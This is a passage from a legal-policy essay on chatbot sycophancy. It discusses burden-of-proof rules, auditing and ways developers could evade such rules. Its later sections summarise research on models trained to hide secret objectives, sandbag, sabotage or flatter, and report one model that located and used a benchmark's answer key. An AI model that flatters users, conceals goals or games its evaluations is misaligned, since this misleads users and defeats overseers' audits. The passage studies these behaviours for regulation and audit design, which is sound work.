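Sample size matters most for rare harms. Suppose one user in 10,000 suffers a crisis in a given month and a sycophantic model doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs about 235,000 people in each group. Ibrahim and colleagues would have needed a trial more than 300 times the size of theirs. OpenAI would have needed about 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 to fill both groups.

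Existing tests probably wouldn't answer the question by themselves, because OpenAI chose to track satisfaction and usage, not welfare. A user who stops logging in may have recovered, switched to a competitor or gone into hospital. The conversations contain more information, since people sometimes write that they have left a job or stopped taking medication. But researchers would have to protect users' privacy, and many users never report what happened next. To measure welfare properly, the company would have to survey both groups some months later, including those who had stopped using the product.

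The GPT-4o update combined several changes, so comparing the old and new versions could not isolate the effect of sycophancy. For that, OpenAI would need two versions that differed in little else. It came close to creating them by accident on the Sunday night after the launch, when it changed the system prompt but not the model. If some users received the new prompt hours before others for reasons unrelated to their behaviour, comparing the two groups' records could serve as a small natural experiment. The records would cover only a few hours of use, so they could show an immediate change in answers or conduct but not dependence that grows over months.

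A longer test would have to keep some people on the more sycophantic version for months, which is hard to justify once a company suspects that version of causing harm. The company could instead give a random group of users a less sycophantic model than its current one, which exposes nobody to more flattery than they would have received anyway. If that group did better, the company would have strong evidence of how its product affects its users. The result would still be an average, so a family in court would have to show that the difference mattered for their relative.

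## Shifting the burden of proof to the developer

The developer holds most of the evidence that both tests depend on. Its files show what it rewarded in training and which versions it rejected, and its A/B tests show how people responded. Workers who sue their employers have a similar problem, and American courts have eased it with burden-shifting, a procedure in which one side makes an initial showing and the other must then answer with evidence or a justification.

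Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. A party with the burden of production must offer some evidence on a point. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the judge or jury. A law that shifts only the burden of production to a developer requires it to offer evidence, but if the law also shifts the burden of persuasion, the developer loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

### The procedure for proving intent

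The procedure for proving disparate treatment comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). An aircraft company laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, who later joined a protest that blocked roads to its plant. When the company advertised for mechanics, Green applied and it turned him down. The Supreme Court said that a worker like Green could make an initial case by showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that it rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. These facts rule out the most common innocent explanations, that the company had no vacancy or that the applicant couldn't do the work.

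The company had to give a lawful reason, and it cited the illegal protest. Green then got a chance to show that this was a pretext, a false reason given to hide the real one.

In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Court held that the employer only has to explain its reasons clearly. It doesn't have to persuade anyone that they are true. The worker has the burden of persuasion throughout, and she can meet it by showing that discrimination was the more likely motive or that the employer's explanation isn't credible.

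*St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) settled what happens when a court disbelieves an employer's explanation for a dismissal. Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor at a halfway house in Missouri, lost his job. The trial judge rejected the reasons his employer gave, but thought a personal grudge might explain the dismissal and ruled against him. The United States and the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, argued in a brief that a worker who discredits every reason the employer offers should win automatically. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that a judge or jury that disbelieves the employer's reasons may infer discrimination but doesn't have to.

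Courts now use this procedure well beyond Title VII, including in age, disability, housing and contract cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026). In the case itself, *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), all nine justices agreed that courts can't demand extra initial evidence from a worker because she belongs to a majority group. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, also criticized the whole procedure as having no basis in the text of Title VII.

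Thomas had practical complaints too. Judges mostly use the procedure at summary judgment, when they decide whether a case needs a trial. At that point a worker only has to show a genuine dispute about the facts, yet the standard wording refers to proving pretext. The procedure also fits cases where the employer had a single motive, although Title VII has allowed a worker to win since 1991 if race was one motive among several. Judges who use it must also sort evidence into direct and circumstantial, which they don't do in most other cases.

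Corbett (2025) asks whether *McDonnell Douglas* will be the next employment precedent to fall. The Supreme Court has so far declined to reconsider it. According to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking summary judgment in employment discrimination litigation* (2026), the Court declined to hear one challenge in late 2025 and another in January 2026, the second without comment or dissent. It declined again in October 2026, in a case that Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* describes.

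### The procedure for proving effect

*Griggs* required employers to justify tests that excluded Black applicants, but it left open who had to prove that a fairer test existed. A federal appeals court soon put that burden on employers when it said in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971) that a practice was necessary only if no acceptable alternative would serve the business as well with less racial impact. Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Supreme Court said that a worker could still raise an alternative after the employer had justified its test, which became the usual third step in these cases.

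In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court eased the employer's burden by holding that it had only to produce evidence of a business justification, while the workers had to persuade the court that the justification was inadequate. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer must now "demonstrate" business necessity, which the Act defines as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion.

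Congress was less clear about alternatives. It told courts to apply the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law on alternatives wasn't settled then either. Under the modern summary in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a worker can win at the third step by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available practice that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs.

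| Step | Proving intent | Proving effect |
|---|---|---|
| Initial case | The worker produces facts that suggest a discriminatory motive, and must persuade the court of those facts | The worker produces evidence of a disparity, and must persuade the court that the practice causes it |
| Answer | The employer produces a lawful reason but doesn't have to persuade anyone | The employer produces evidence of business necessity, and must persuade the court |
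| Reply | The worker produces evidence of pretext, and must persuade the court that the employer discriminated | The worker produces a less discriminatory alternative, and must persuade the court that it would work and that the employer refuses it |

The 1991 Act specifies who must prove business necessity, but not how strict the standard is. *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*, by Spiropoulos, describes a burden that began heavy after *Griggs* and became lighter in later cases. In 1999, one federal appeals court took a strict view in a dispute over a running test for Philadelphia's transit police that far fewer women than men passed. It held that the cutoff had to reflect the minimum needed to do the job, so the transit authority couldn't defend it just by saying that fitter officers are better. The authority asked the Supreme Court to hear the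 case, and the Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. The same distinction between useful and necessary matters when a developer says that flattery improves its product.

### An intent procedure for sycophancy

Suppose a statute forbids developers to train or select a chatbot to flatter people in order to increase engagement. A claimant could make an initial case by showing that

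- the chatbot answers a neutral question correctly but gives a more agreeable answer when the user hints at wanting one;
- the developer used session length, return visits or retention to train the model, choose between versions or set managers' bonuses;
- the developer had a less flattering version that it could have released;
- it released the more flattering version after seeing that this version did better on engagement.

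Like Green's qualifications, these facts rule out the most likely innocent explanations, which are that the chatbot lacked the relevant information or that the developer had no other model to use.

An outsider can prove the first item with an ordinary user account, but proving the others requires the developer's documents or a whistleblower. The procedure can help a claimant organise the developer's files, but it can't help her obtain them because courts apply it after the two sides have exchanged evidence.

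The developer would answer that it chose the version for another reason, which might be that the model wrote better code or that users preferred its answers. Under *Burdine*, a clear explanation would be enough, even if the judge doubted it. The claimant would then try to show that the explanation was a pretext. If the developer said it chose the model for its coding, that would look false if the rejected version had the same coding scores, and even more so if the coding results arrived a week after the decision.

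But an honest explanation can still fail to answer the accusation. An employer that says it rejected Green for blocking a road has given a reason other than race, but a developer that says "people liked this version more and came back more often" may be describing flattery, quality or both. OpenAI's spokeswoman left the same doubt when she said that return visits show usefulness. If return visits really were the reason for releasing HH, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, a claimant can't call that reason a pretext and has to prove that the company understood why people were coming back.

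A legislature would therefore have to decide which reasons satisfy the developer's burden of proof. It could say that user preference doesn't count unless the developer tested whether flattery explained it. Developers would then have to produce test results rather than a company statement. This comes close to an effect rule, though, because a developer would lose for failing to test, whatever its intent.

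Thomas's point about mixed motives applies more strongly to chatbots than to jobs. The people who decide whether to launch a chatbot weigh test scores, cost, speed, safety and usage together, and they may disagree about which mattered. A claimant who had to show that every other reason was false would almost never succeed. The statutory test should be whether engagement through flattery was one of the developer's reasons, as it is for race under Title VII.

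Even in that form, the procedure lets the developer win when the evidence is balanced. If OpenAI says it kept GG, the version it went back to, for its gains in mathematics and coding, and nobody can show that a less sycophantic version could have had the same gains, OpenAI wins. That is the right result if the law is meant to condemn a bad purpose, but users still have the same model.

### An effect procedure for sycophancy

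Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, argues that disparate impact is often the only workable way to challenge algorithmic discrimination because AI has no intentions. That overstates the case, since developers do have intentions and leave records of them. Still, a claimant who relies on effect can start with evidence of how the chatbot behaves.

The claimant would first have to persuade the court that the chatbot is preference-sensitive or that its sycophancy harms users. If she argues harm, she must also prove causation. Either way, she would normally have to identify the responsible practice. Title VII requires this of workers, but lets them treat an employer's whole decision-making process as one practice if its parts can't be separated. Chatbot claimants would need the same allowance, since OpenAI itself thought the April 2025 flattery came from several changes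 acting together.

The developer would then have to persuade the court that the design serves a legitimate purpose and is necessary for that purpose. For instance, it might show that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations makes it a better tutor, and that the extra agreement is a side effect of that memory. Finally, the claimant could propose an available model or training method that serves the same purpose with less sycophancy.

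#### A worked case

Imagine a developer that trained two versions of a general assistant and released version A. All the figures are invented.

| | Version A (released) | Version B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference sensitivity, on 1,000 paired prompts | 14 points | 5 points |
| Tasks done correctly, out of 2,000 | 81% | 80% |
| Trial users still active after 30 days | 62% | 61% |

For version A, 180 answers moved towards what the user wanted and 40 moved away, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 17 points for its preference sensitivity. For version B, 90 moved towards and 40 away, which gives an interval of about 3 to 7 points. Version A's answers clearly depend on what people want to hear, so the claimant has made her initial case.

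The developer replies that version A is more helpful. It scored one point higher on the tasks, but with 2,000 tasks per version, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.5 points, so the developer can't persuade a court of this. Retention hardly differs either. If 10 million people try the assistant and one in 20 of those who stay pays $20 a month, version A earns $6.2 million a month and version B $6.1 million. The claimant should win because she can point to version B, which the developer built, tested and rejected.

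If version B had done only 70% of the tasks, she should lose on this evidence, because a chatbot that fails at more of its work doesn't serve the same purpose. She would need another alternative.

If version B's retention were lowered to 52% and everything else in the table stayed the same, version B would earn $5.2 million a month, $1 million less than version A. Would that shortfall be enough for the developer to claim necessity?

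Discrimination law gives it some support. Black and colleagues report that courts have rejected alternatives with high costs, especially when it was unclear whether they would reduce the disparity. Some courts ask for an alternative that is "equally effective", and a developer could say that keeping customers is part of a product's effectiveness. But other authorities expect businesses to give up some money. The *Lorillard* court said that avoiding extra administrative costs "is not a business purpose" that can save an otherwise unlawful practice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further in its cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, which let car dealers add to borrowers' interest rates. It proposed three alternatives, all of which would have cost the lenders interest revenue.

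The answer ought to depend on why people left version B. If the developer gives it version A's friendlier tone, without the agreement, and retention rises to 59% while preference sensitivity stays at 5 points, then most of the loss came from coldness, and the claimant now has a better alternative. (The prompt for accuracy and warmth in FIGS had a similar effect.) The remaining three-point gap in retention is worth $300,000 a month. If further tests show that those users stayed with version A because it flattered them, the developer is asking the court to excuse sycophancy because it is profitable, and that defence would become stronger as the profits from flattery grew.

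Courts rejected a similar argument in employment law when Pan American Airways said that its passengers preferred female flight attendants. The comparison is imperfect because the passengers' preference harmed male applicants, whereas chatbot users' preference for flattery mostly harms the users themselves. That is a reason to give their preference more weight, and an adult might reasonably prefer the nicer chatbot.

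So a court should count only what users lose. If people leave version B and stop using chatbots, some of them give up help, such as the gain in accuracy that Conlon and Schwardmann measured. If they leave for a competitor that flatters them more, the change has protected nobody, which is a reason to apply the same rule to every developer. The developer's $300,000 loss should matter only if it would close a service that benefits its users, and a developer that claims this should have to prove it.

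### Who should look for the alternative, and how hard

The claimant's case was easy in this example because version B already existed and she knew about it. Claimants usually don't know of a less discriminatory alternative, and Black and colleagues argue that in discrimination cases the business should have to search for one. Their argument rests on model multiplicity, a finding from computer science that almost any prediction task has many models with about the same accuracy that make their mistakes on different people. Some of these models will therefore exclude fewer members of a disadvantaged group. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) likewise describes algorithmic disparities as more often unintentional and avoidable.

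Black and colleagues say that if a fairer model of equal quality almost certainly exists, it makes little sense to call the current one "necessary" and then ask an outsider who lacks the data, money and training code to find the replacement. The developer regularly compares models to find the most accurate one and could record their disparities while doing so. Black and colleagues would make a reasonable search part of the employer's justification at the second step. At the third step, the worker could still propose an alternative that the employer had missed. If the employer had found an alternative and rejected it, that model would become evidence against the employer.

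In one example, Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applications, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs, adjusted the training settings, and found versions with smaller disparities and comparable performance.

A serious argument against shifting the burden is that a business can never finish proving that no better model exists. When the US housing department put the burden of finding alternatives on plaintiffs in 2013, it said this avoided making either party "prove a negative". Black and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only for a reasonable search, but someone must then decide what is reasonable.

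Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. A developer may stop when

b × (expected reduction in disparity from one more model) ≤ c.

The developer can't observe the expected reduction, but it can put a ceiling on it. If it has trained t models at random from the same procedure, then with confidence 1 − α the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

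1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

With α set at 5%, that chance is at most 44% after 10 models and 11% after 60. The measure can't fall below zero, so if the best of 60 models has a preference sensitivity of 5 points, one more attempt can be expected to remove at most 0.11 × 5, or about 0.6 points. The actual gain will usually be much smaller. When Hays and colleagues retrained models on public lending, employment and mortgage data, the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10. A developer could show a court this calculation as evidence that it had looked hard enough. If it had tested the models on only a limited set of prompts, it would also have to assume that luck contributes at least as much to each new best score as to the previous one, because otherwise the real improvement could be larger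 than the measured one.

These were small models that take moments to train, and no developer will train 60 frontier chatbots to meet a legal test. The evidence for multiplicity also comes from credit, hiring and housing rather than chatbots. But a chatbot developer can create alternatives without starting from scratch, by repeating the last stage of training with a different reward or rewriting the system prompt. It often has several candidates already, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 update. Running a few hundred paired prompts on each of those would have been a small but useful search. Changing the reward deliberately would probably help more than repeating the same training, since a reward that favours agreement will favour it in every run.

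A duty to search for alternatives also depends on how performance is defined, since an alternative must perform as well as the original. Black and colleagues warn courts not to defer to a company's own definition, because a narrow enough one excludes every alternative. If a chatbot developer defined performance as user ratings, a less sycophantic model would fail by definition, because people rate sycophantic answers more highly. The developer should have to measure performance in a way that flattery can't improve, such as whether the code runs or the tax calculation is correct.

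### Product liability and hiring law

California's product liability law places more of the burden of proof on the manufacturer than Title VII places on an employer. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. As he scrambled away, falling lumber hit him. His experts said the loader should have had outriggers (arms that steady it against the ground), a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts said that Barker had used the loader on terrain it wasn't built for, and that seat belts would have made it harder to escape. The jury found for the manufacturer, 10 to 2.

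The court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had defined a defect too narrowly. It set out two ways to prove that a design is defective. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. It is also defective if the plaintiff proves that the design caused his injury and the manufacturer fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In weighing benefits against risks, a jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and its drawbacks for the product and the consumer.

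The manufacturer has the burden of persuasion on the second test. One reason the court gave is that the feasibility and cost of other designs are "technical matters peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". This reason applies to a chatbot developer at least as well as to a maker of loaders.

Under this rule the developer of version A would have to prove that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks. The claimant wouldn't have to find version B, although finding it would help her. A thorough search for alternatives wouldn't protect the developer. The court said that a manufacturer can take every reasonable precaution and still be liable if the jury concludes in hindsight that the design was unsafe. Black and colleagues would excuse a developer that searched reasonably and found nothing, at least until the claimant found an alternative herself.

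Under *Barker*, however, the burden shifts only after the plaintiff proves that the design caused an injury, and for sycophancy that is the hardest part to prove. Someone whose chatbot flatters them but who has suffered no injury has no claim. The consumer-expectations test wouldn't help much either. The court noted that consumers often don't know how safe a product could be, and people in experiments have judged a sycophantic chatbot to be unbiased.

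*Barker* also covers only products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, which returns the burden of finding one to the person least able to do it.

Connecticut has found a gentler method in its hiring law. SB 5, the Act that also contains the state's chatbot rules, amends the law on employment discrimination to cover automated decisions with a discriminatory effect. As DLA Piper quoted the provision in May 2026, before the governor signed the Act, courts must consider "any evidence, or lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing" or similar efforts. They are to look at the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the tests, at the results, and at what the employer did about them. DLA Piper gave the starting date as 1 October 2026. (Its account of the chatbot clauses followed wording that the legislature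 replaced, so the enacted text of this provision could differ too.)

The Connecticut provision specifies what may count as evidence but lets the court decide how much it proves, so neither burden shifts. Its main advantage is that the court can also consider a "lack of evidence" of testing. If test results can only hurt a company, its lawyers will advise against testing. In Connecticut, an employer that never tested has to explain why, while one that tested and fixed the problems it found can use that in its favour. Applied to chatbots, the provision would have counted against OpenAI in April 2025, when its release process included no sycophancy evaluation. After OpenAI promised to add one, the provision would have counted in its favour, provided it acted on the results.

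A legislature could combine this with a burden that does shift. The claimant would first have to prove preference sensitivity. If the developer had recent, competent tests and a record of responding to them, it would then only have to produce a justification. Otherwise, it would have to persuade the court to accept one. This rule would reward testing more predictably than an instruction to "consider" it.

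### What could go wrong

Small developers will say they can't afford this. Many build apps on another company's model and can't retrain it, and a single expert witness may cost more than they earn in a month. But the initial test costs little, and the stopping rule from Hays and colleagues adjusts to size if b reflects the number of users. An improvement to an app with 10,000 users is worth far less than the same improvement to one with 100 million, so the smaller developer may stop searching sooner. For an app built on another company's model, a reasonable search might mean trying several system prompts and comparing two suppliers. Legislators can also exempt the smallest firms, as Title VII does for employers with fewer than 15 workers. But a tiny companion app can seriously harm the few people who depend on it, so it would be wiser to exempt these firms only from the search and still hold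 them to the rest of the rule.

Trade secrecy is a serious objection. To justify version A, a developer may have to reveal reward weights, rejected models and retention figures that its competitors would want to see. Judges can restrict such material to lawyers and experts, as they routinely do in patent cases. A neutral expert could also run the developer's scoring system on flattering and candid answers and report only which scored higher. Both arrangements still carry some risk of a leak and keep the public from checking the result. But a developer that wants to rely on a justification can't reasonably refuse to let anyone examine it, and one that prefers secrecy can release the less sycophantic model instead.

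Developers may also pay to settle weak claims. In a 2025 dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that class actions that include uninjured people let lawyers "coerce businesses into costly settlements", according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices’ Musings Offer New Workplace Litigation Strategies*. The other eight justices had dismissed the case, which concerned a company's self-service kiosks and blind customers, without ruling on the issue of uninjured class members. Sycophancy would make the problem worse because a chatbot flatters nearly all its users but injures few of them. If 5 million users each claimed $100, the developer would face $500 million in claims. A 5% chance of losing would then carry an expected cost of $25 million, and a cautious company might pay that to end a case it would probably win. Shifting the burden of persuasion to the developer raises its chance of losing, and therefore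 the price of settlement.

The remedy is to shift the burden of proof for orders to change the model, but not for damages. A claimant who proves only preference sensitivity could get such an order unless the developer could justify that sensitivity. To get damages, she would have to prove her own injury in the ordinary way. A legislature could also let only public prosecutors use the shifted burden. They have less reason than private lawyers to file weak cases for their settlement value, although they have political reasons of their own.

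Another question is how much sycophancy should be enough to shift the burden. Employment law has a shortcut called the four-fifths rule. Under guidelines that four federal agencies issued in 1978, enforcers would generally treat a test as having an adverse impact if one group's pass rate was below 80% of the highest group's. The 80% threshold is easy to apply but has no deep justification, and the guidelines allowed that smaller differences could matter and larger ones might not.

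Copying the 80% rule for chatbots would produce strange results. Suppose the burden shifted whenever a chatbot's approval rate without a hint of the user's hopes was below 80% of its rate with one. A chatbot that approved 72% of business plans for hopeful users and 60% for everyone else would not trigger the shift, because 60 is 83% of 72. A chatbot that endorsed skipping a prescribed medicine in 3% of conversations with people who hoped to hear it, and in 1% of the others, would fall far below the threshold. A threshold of 5 percentage points would reverse both results. With small samples, a single answer could decide the outcome. If a chatbot approved 30 of 40 plans with the hint and 24 of 40 without it, the ratio would be exactly 80%, and one more refusal without the hint would shift the burden.

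A threshold is still useful to engineers, who need to know what to aim for before a launch. It does the least damage if crossing it requires the developer to explain the result but doesn't establish liability. The threshold should vary with the stakes, so that 2 points matter for medicines but not for poems. An investigator should also have to show that the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold. With only 40 business plans, she would almost never be able to show this and would have to test more.

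Whatever the thresholds, the legislature should write the procedure into the statute rather than refer to Title VII. Congress had to pass a law to undo *Wards Cove*, and two justices now want to reconsider *McDonnell Douglas* because judges invented it. The federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact, and the Supreme Court is about to review the role of such evidence in a school admissions case. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says the case could affect employment law too. If a sycophancy statute borrowed its burdens from Title VII, a ruling on school admissions could change what the statute means.

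## How each rule could be gamed and audited

A developer can satisfy an intent rule by changing what its files show, or an effect rule by changing what a test measures. Either way, its chatbot may flatter people as much as before. Most of these tactics have a remedy, but many remedies need access that outsiders don't have.

### Complying with an intent rule on paper

If a law forbids developers to reward a model for session length or return visits, the easiest way around it is to reward a proxy, a permitted quantity that tends to rise with the forbidden one. Users' ratings would probably work, since flattery tends to raise both ratings and return visits. A written rubric would be even harder to object to, because it could reward values such as empathy and social harmony. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked both as likely to encourage sycophancy, but no legislature would ban them.

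A rule can avoid this problem by defining the forbidden reward by its results. An auditor can then check for it by running the scoring system on flattering and candid answers. She could also examine the ratings before anyone trains a model on them, because Shapira and colleagues proved that a particular bias in raters' choices predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

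A developer could also keep flattery out of the reward and put it into an earlier stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models. In one of them, OLMo 3, the average score on the ELEPHANT tests of social sycophancy rose from 53% to 84% after fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training then added only 4 points. In all nine comparisons (three models on three benchmarks), the score after fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine.

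These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and unlike GPT-4o, none of them learned from the ratings of hundreds of millions of users. The result therefore doesn't show that thumbs-up rewards are harmless, but it means that a rule limited to rewards could miss most of the problem. Auditors would also need the example answers used in training. Yang and colleagues scored each training dataset by how strongly it activated the model's internal representation of sycophancy, and in every model the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers. They could do this only because the developers had published their data and intermediate versions of the models, which the makers of leading commercial chatbots don't do.

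A company that never trains on engagement can still use it to choose which model to release. Georgetown Law (2025) and the attorneys general both recommended separating revenue optimisation from decisions about model safety. One team could decide which candidates are safe to release without seeing their retention figures, and another could choose among those that passed. This would stop the worst models, but if flattery keeps users, the second team will tend to pick the most flattering model that passed. With a limit of 5 points of preference sensitivity, the company's releases would drift towards 5. To prevent that, the law would have to require the company to choose the least sycophantic of the candidates that work about equally well.

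Managers who worry about lawsuits can keep their decisions out of writing. They can't do this with the reward, because the training software reads its weights from a file, but they can easily leave out the reason for choosing one model over another. Georgetown Law proposes making companies document who authorised each release. A statute could also require a signed memo that lists the candidates, their sycophancy results and the reason for the choice. An executive could still invent a respectable reason, but she would have to commit to it before any lawsuit, and her colleagues could contradict her. If the memo was missing, a court could assume that it would have hurt the company, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

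The last tactic is to avoid measuring sycophancy at all. American law sometimes treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that this could count as knowledge, because the company believed a patent was highly likely and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. A developer that never runs a sycophancy test is harder to catch, because even after a warning from the attorneys general it can argue that doing nothing isn't a deliberate step. California's dark-pattern rules count deliberate ignorance against a business, but a prosecutor must still prove it was deliberate. Requiring a test of every release would be simpler, because a missing result would itself be a violation.

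### Looking for a hidden objective

If a company's records are incomplete or dishonest, an auditor may try to work out from the model what its training rewarded. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is possible by giving a model a secret goal and asking teams who didn't know the goal to find it.

The goal was a kind of sycophancy towards the scoring system. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to keep its goal secret. The model also exploited biases left out of this second step, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

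| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's weights and training data | Yes, all three |
| One team | Conversations with the model only | No |

The successful teams searched the training data, used prompts to extract what the model had learned, and examined its internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into recognisable features. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team lacked it, and that team might have failed for other reasons. Searching the data was also unusually productive because the documents described the biases outright, whereas a commercial developer's training data is unlikely to explain why the model should flatter people.

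Later studies replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), a single agent found the objective from the Marks experiment in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search of the training data. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same puzzle, so they may do worse on other models.

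*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of targets. The researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each and not to confess it. Given ten guesses, an agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. It raised the rate to 58%, higher than any tool that read the model's internal activity. Every tool's success depended on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest targets, which learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but in only 22% on the hardest, which learned it from example conversations. Sycophancy in real chatbots probably resembles the harder case.

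Three of the 14 behaviours are close to sycophancy. Agents reliably recognised flattery and attempts to form an emotional bond just by chatting, because models with those behaviours showed them in ordinary replies. Deferring to users who are wrong was harder to spot. The chatting agent found it in 17 of 64 runs, and an agent that could also read the results of longer automated conversations found it in 41. An investigator with an ordinary account can therefore detect flattery but may miss a chatbot that defers to users when they are wrong.

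#### Reading the data or questioning the model

AuditBench didn't give its agents the training data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested how much that data helps, compared with questioning the model. An AI auditor had to distinguish eight models fine-tuned to be harmful from five harmless ones. Its score was the AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful model a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The auditor scored 0.849 with the training data alone and 0.563 when it could only question the models. With both it scored 0.788, less than with the data alone, so extra access can distract an auditor as well as help. The gap between training data and questioning may be smaller for sycophancy, which is often accidental and visible, unlike the deliberate, hidden harm in these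 models.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also found that an auditing program with access only to a model's final predictions did no better than chance at detecting manipulation, however much data or computing power it had. It did better when it had access to the model's inner layers. The researchers had designed the manipulation to produce plausible outputs, which almost guaranteed that an audit of outputs alone would fail, but a developer that wanted to hide something would design it the same way.

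Under an intent rule, access to the training data is probably more useful to an auditor than unlimited permission to question the chatbot, because the data and the reward specification are evidence of the design objective. The chatbot's answers show only what training produced, and neither kind of evidence shows what anyone at the company wanted.

#### Accusing an innocent developer

Auditors who expect to find a problem often report one that isn't there. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities. On its first attempt, the team classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't hiding anything. When it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Its opponents had tried to mislead it by giving those three models odd but harmless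 habits, such as using double negatives. Commercial chatbots have many odd habits that nobody planted, and these could mislead auditors too.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) had an AI auditor read a model's answers and either describe its hidden quirk or say that it had none. When the model had no planted quirk, the auditor said so only about half the time in two versions of the test, and rarely when the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal. Most of its false reports described vague, benign-sounding goals that could fit almost any model. In *AuditBench*, agents mistook a model's steadily growing enthusiasm for sycophancy.

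Such errors matter more when few developers are guilty. Suppose that one developer in five has trained a model to flatter, and that an audit flags 60% of the guilty and 50% of the innocent. The chance that a flagged developer is guilty is then

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 23%.

A regulator could use an audit like this to decide whose files to request, but not whom to fine. The regulator should also make auditors examine some models known to comply with the rule, without telling them which, so that everyone can see how often they wrongly report a violation.

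Human judgement may improve automated audits. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher working with an automated auditor correctly classified five models within two hours, three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work and two that had not. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur. It had detected the other two in individual transcripts, but lost the evidence by averaging across thousands. The saboteurs weren't trying to hide, which made the task easier. An auditor testing for sycophancy should likewise read the worst conversations as well as calculate the mean.

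### Passing an effect test without improving

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them. Anthropic has used AI agents to train models to score better on alignment tests, and it warned that such tests "are only proxies for real-world misalignment". The company was trying to make its models safer, but a developer that cared only about its score could use the same methods.

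The usual protection is a secret test set. An auditor could publish 1,000 practice prompts and keep another 1,000 of the same kind for the official test. If a chatbot had a preference sensitivity of 3 points on the published prompts and 11 on the secret ones, its developer would need to explain the gap. Secrecy is hard to maintain, though. A company can record any prompts sent to its servers, so the auditor needs new prompts for each round or a copy of the model on her own computers. The model may also find the answers itself. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which web-research benchmark it was taking, located the answer key and used it.

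A developer can also exploit the many tests that count how often a model abandons its answer when the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes up how far the user moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose an objection lowers each of two models' confidence in a correct answer by 20 percentage points. The first falls from 60% to 40% and changes its answer, while the second falls from 95% to 75% and doesn't. Training a model to be more confident could therefore improve its score without changing the user's influence. An auditor can check for this by asking each question many times, with and without the objection, and comparing how far the probability of each answer shifts.

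#### When the model recognises the test

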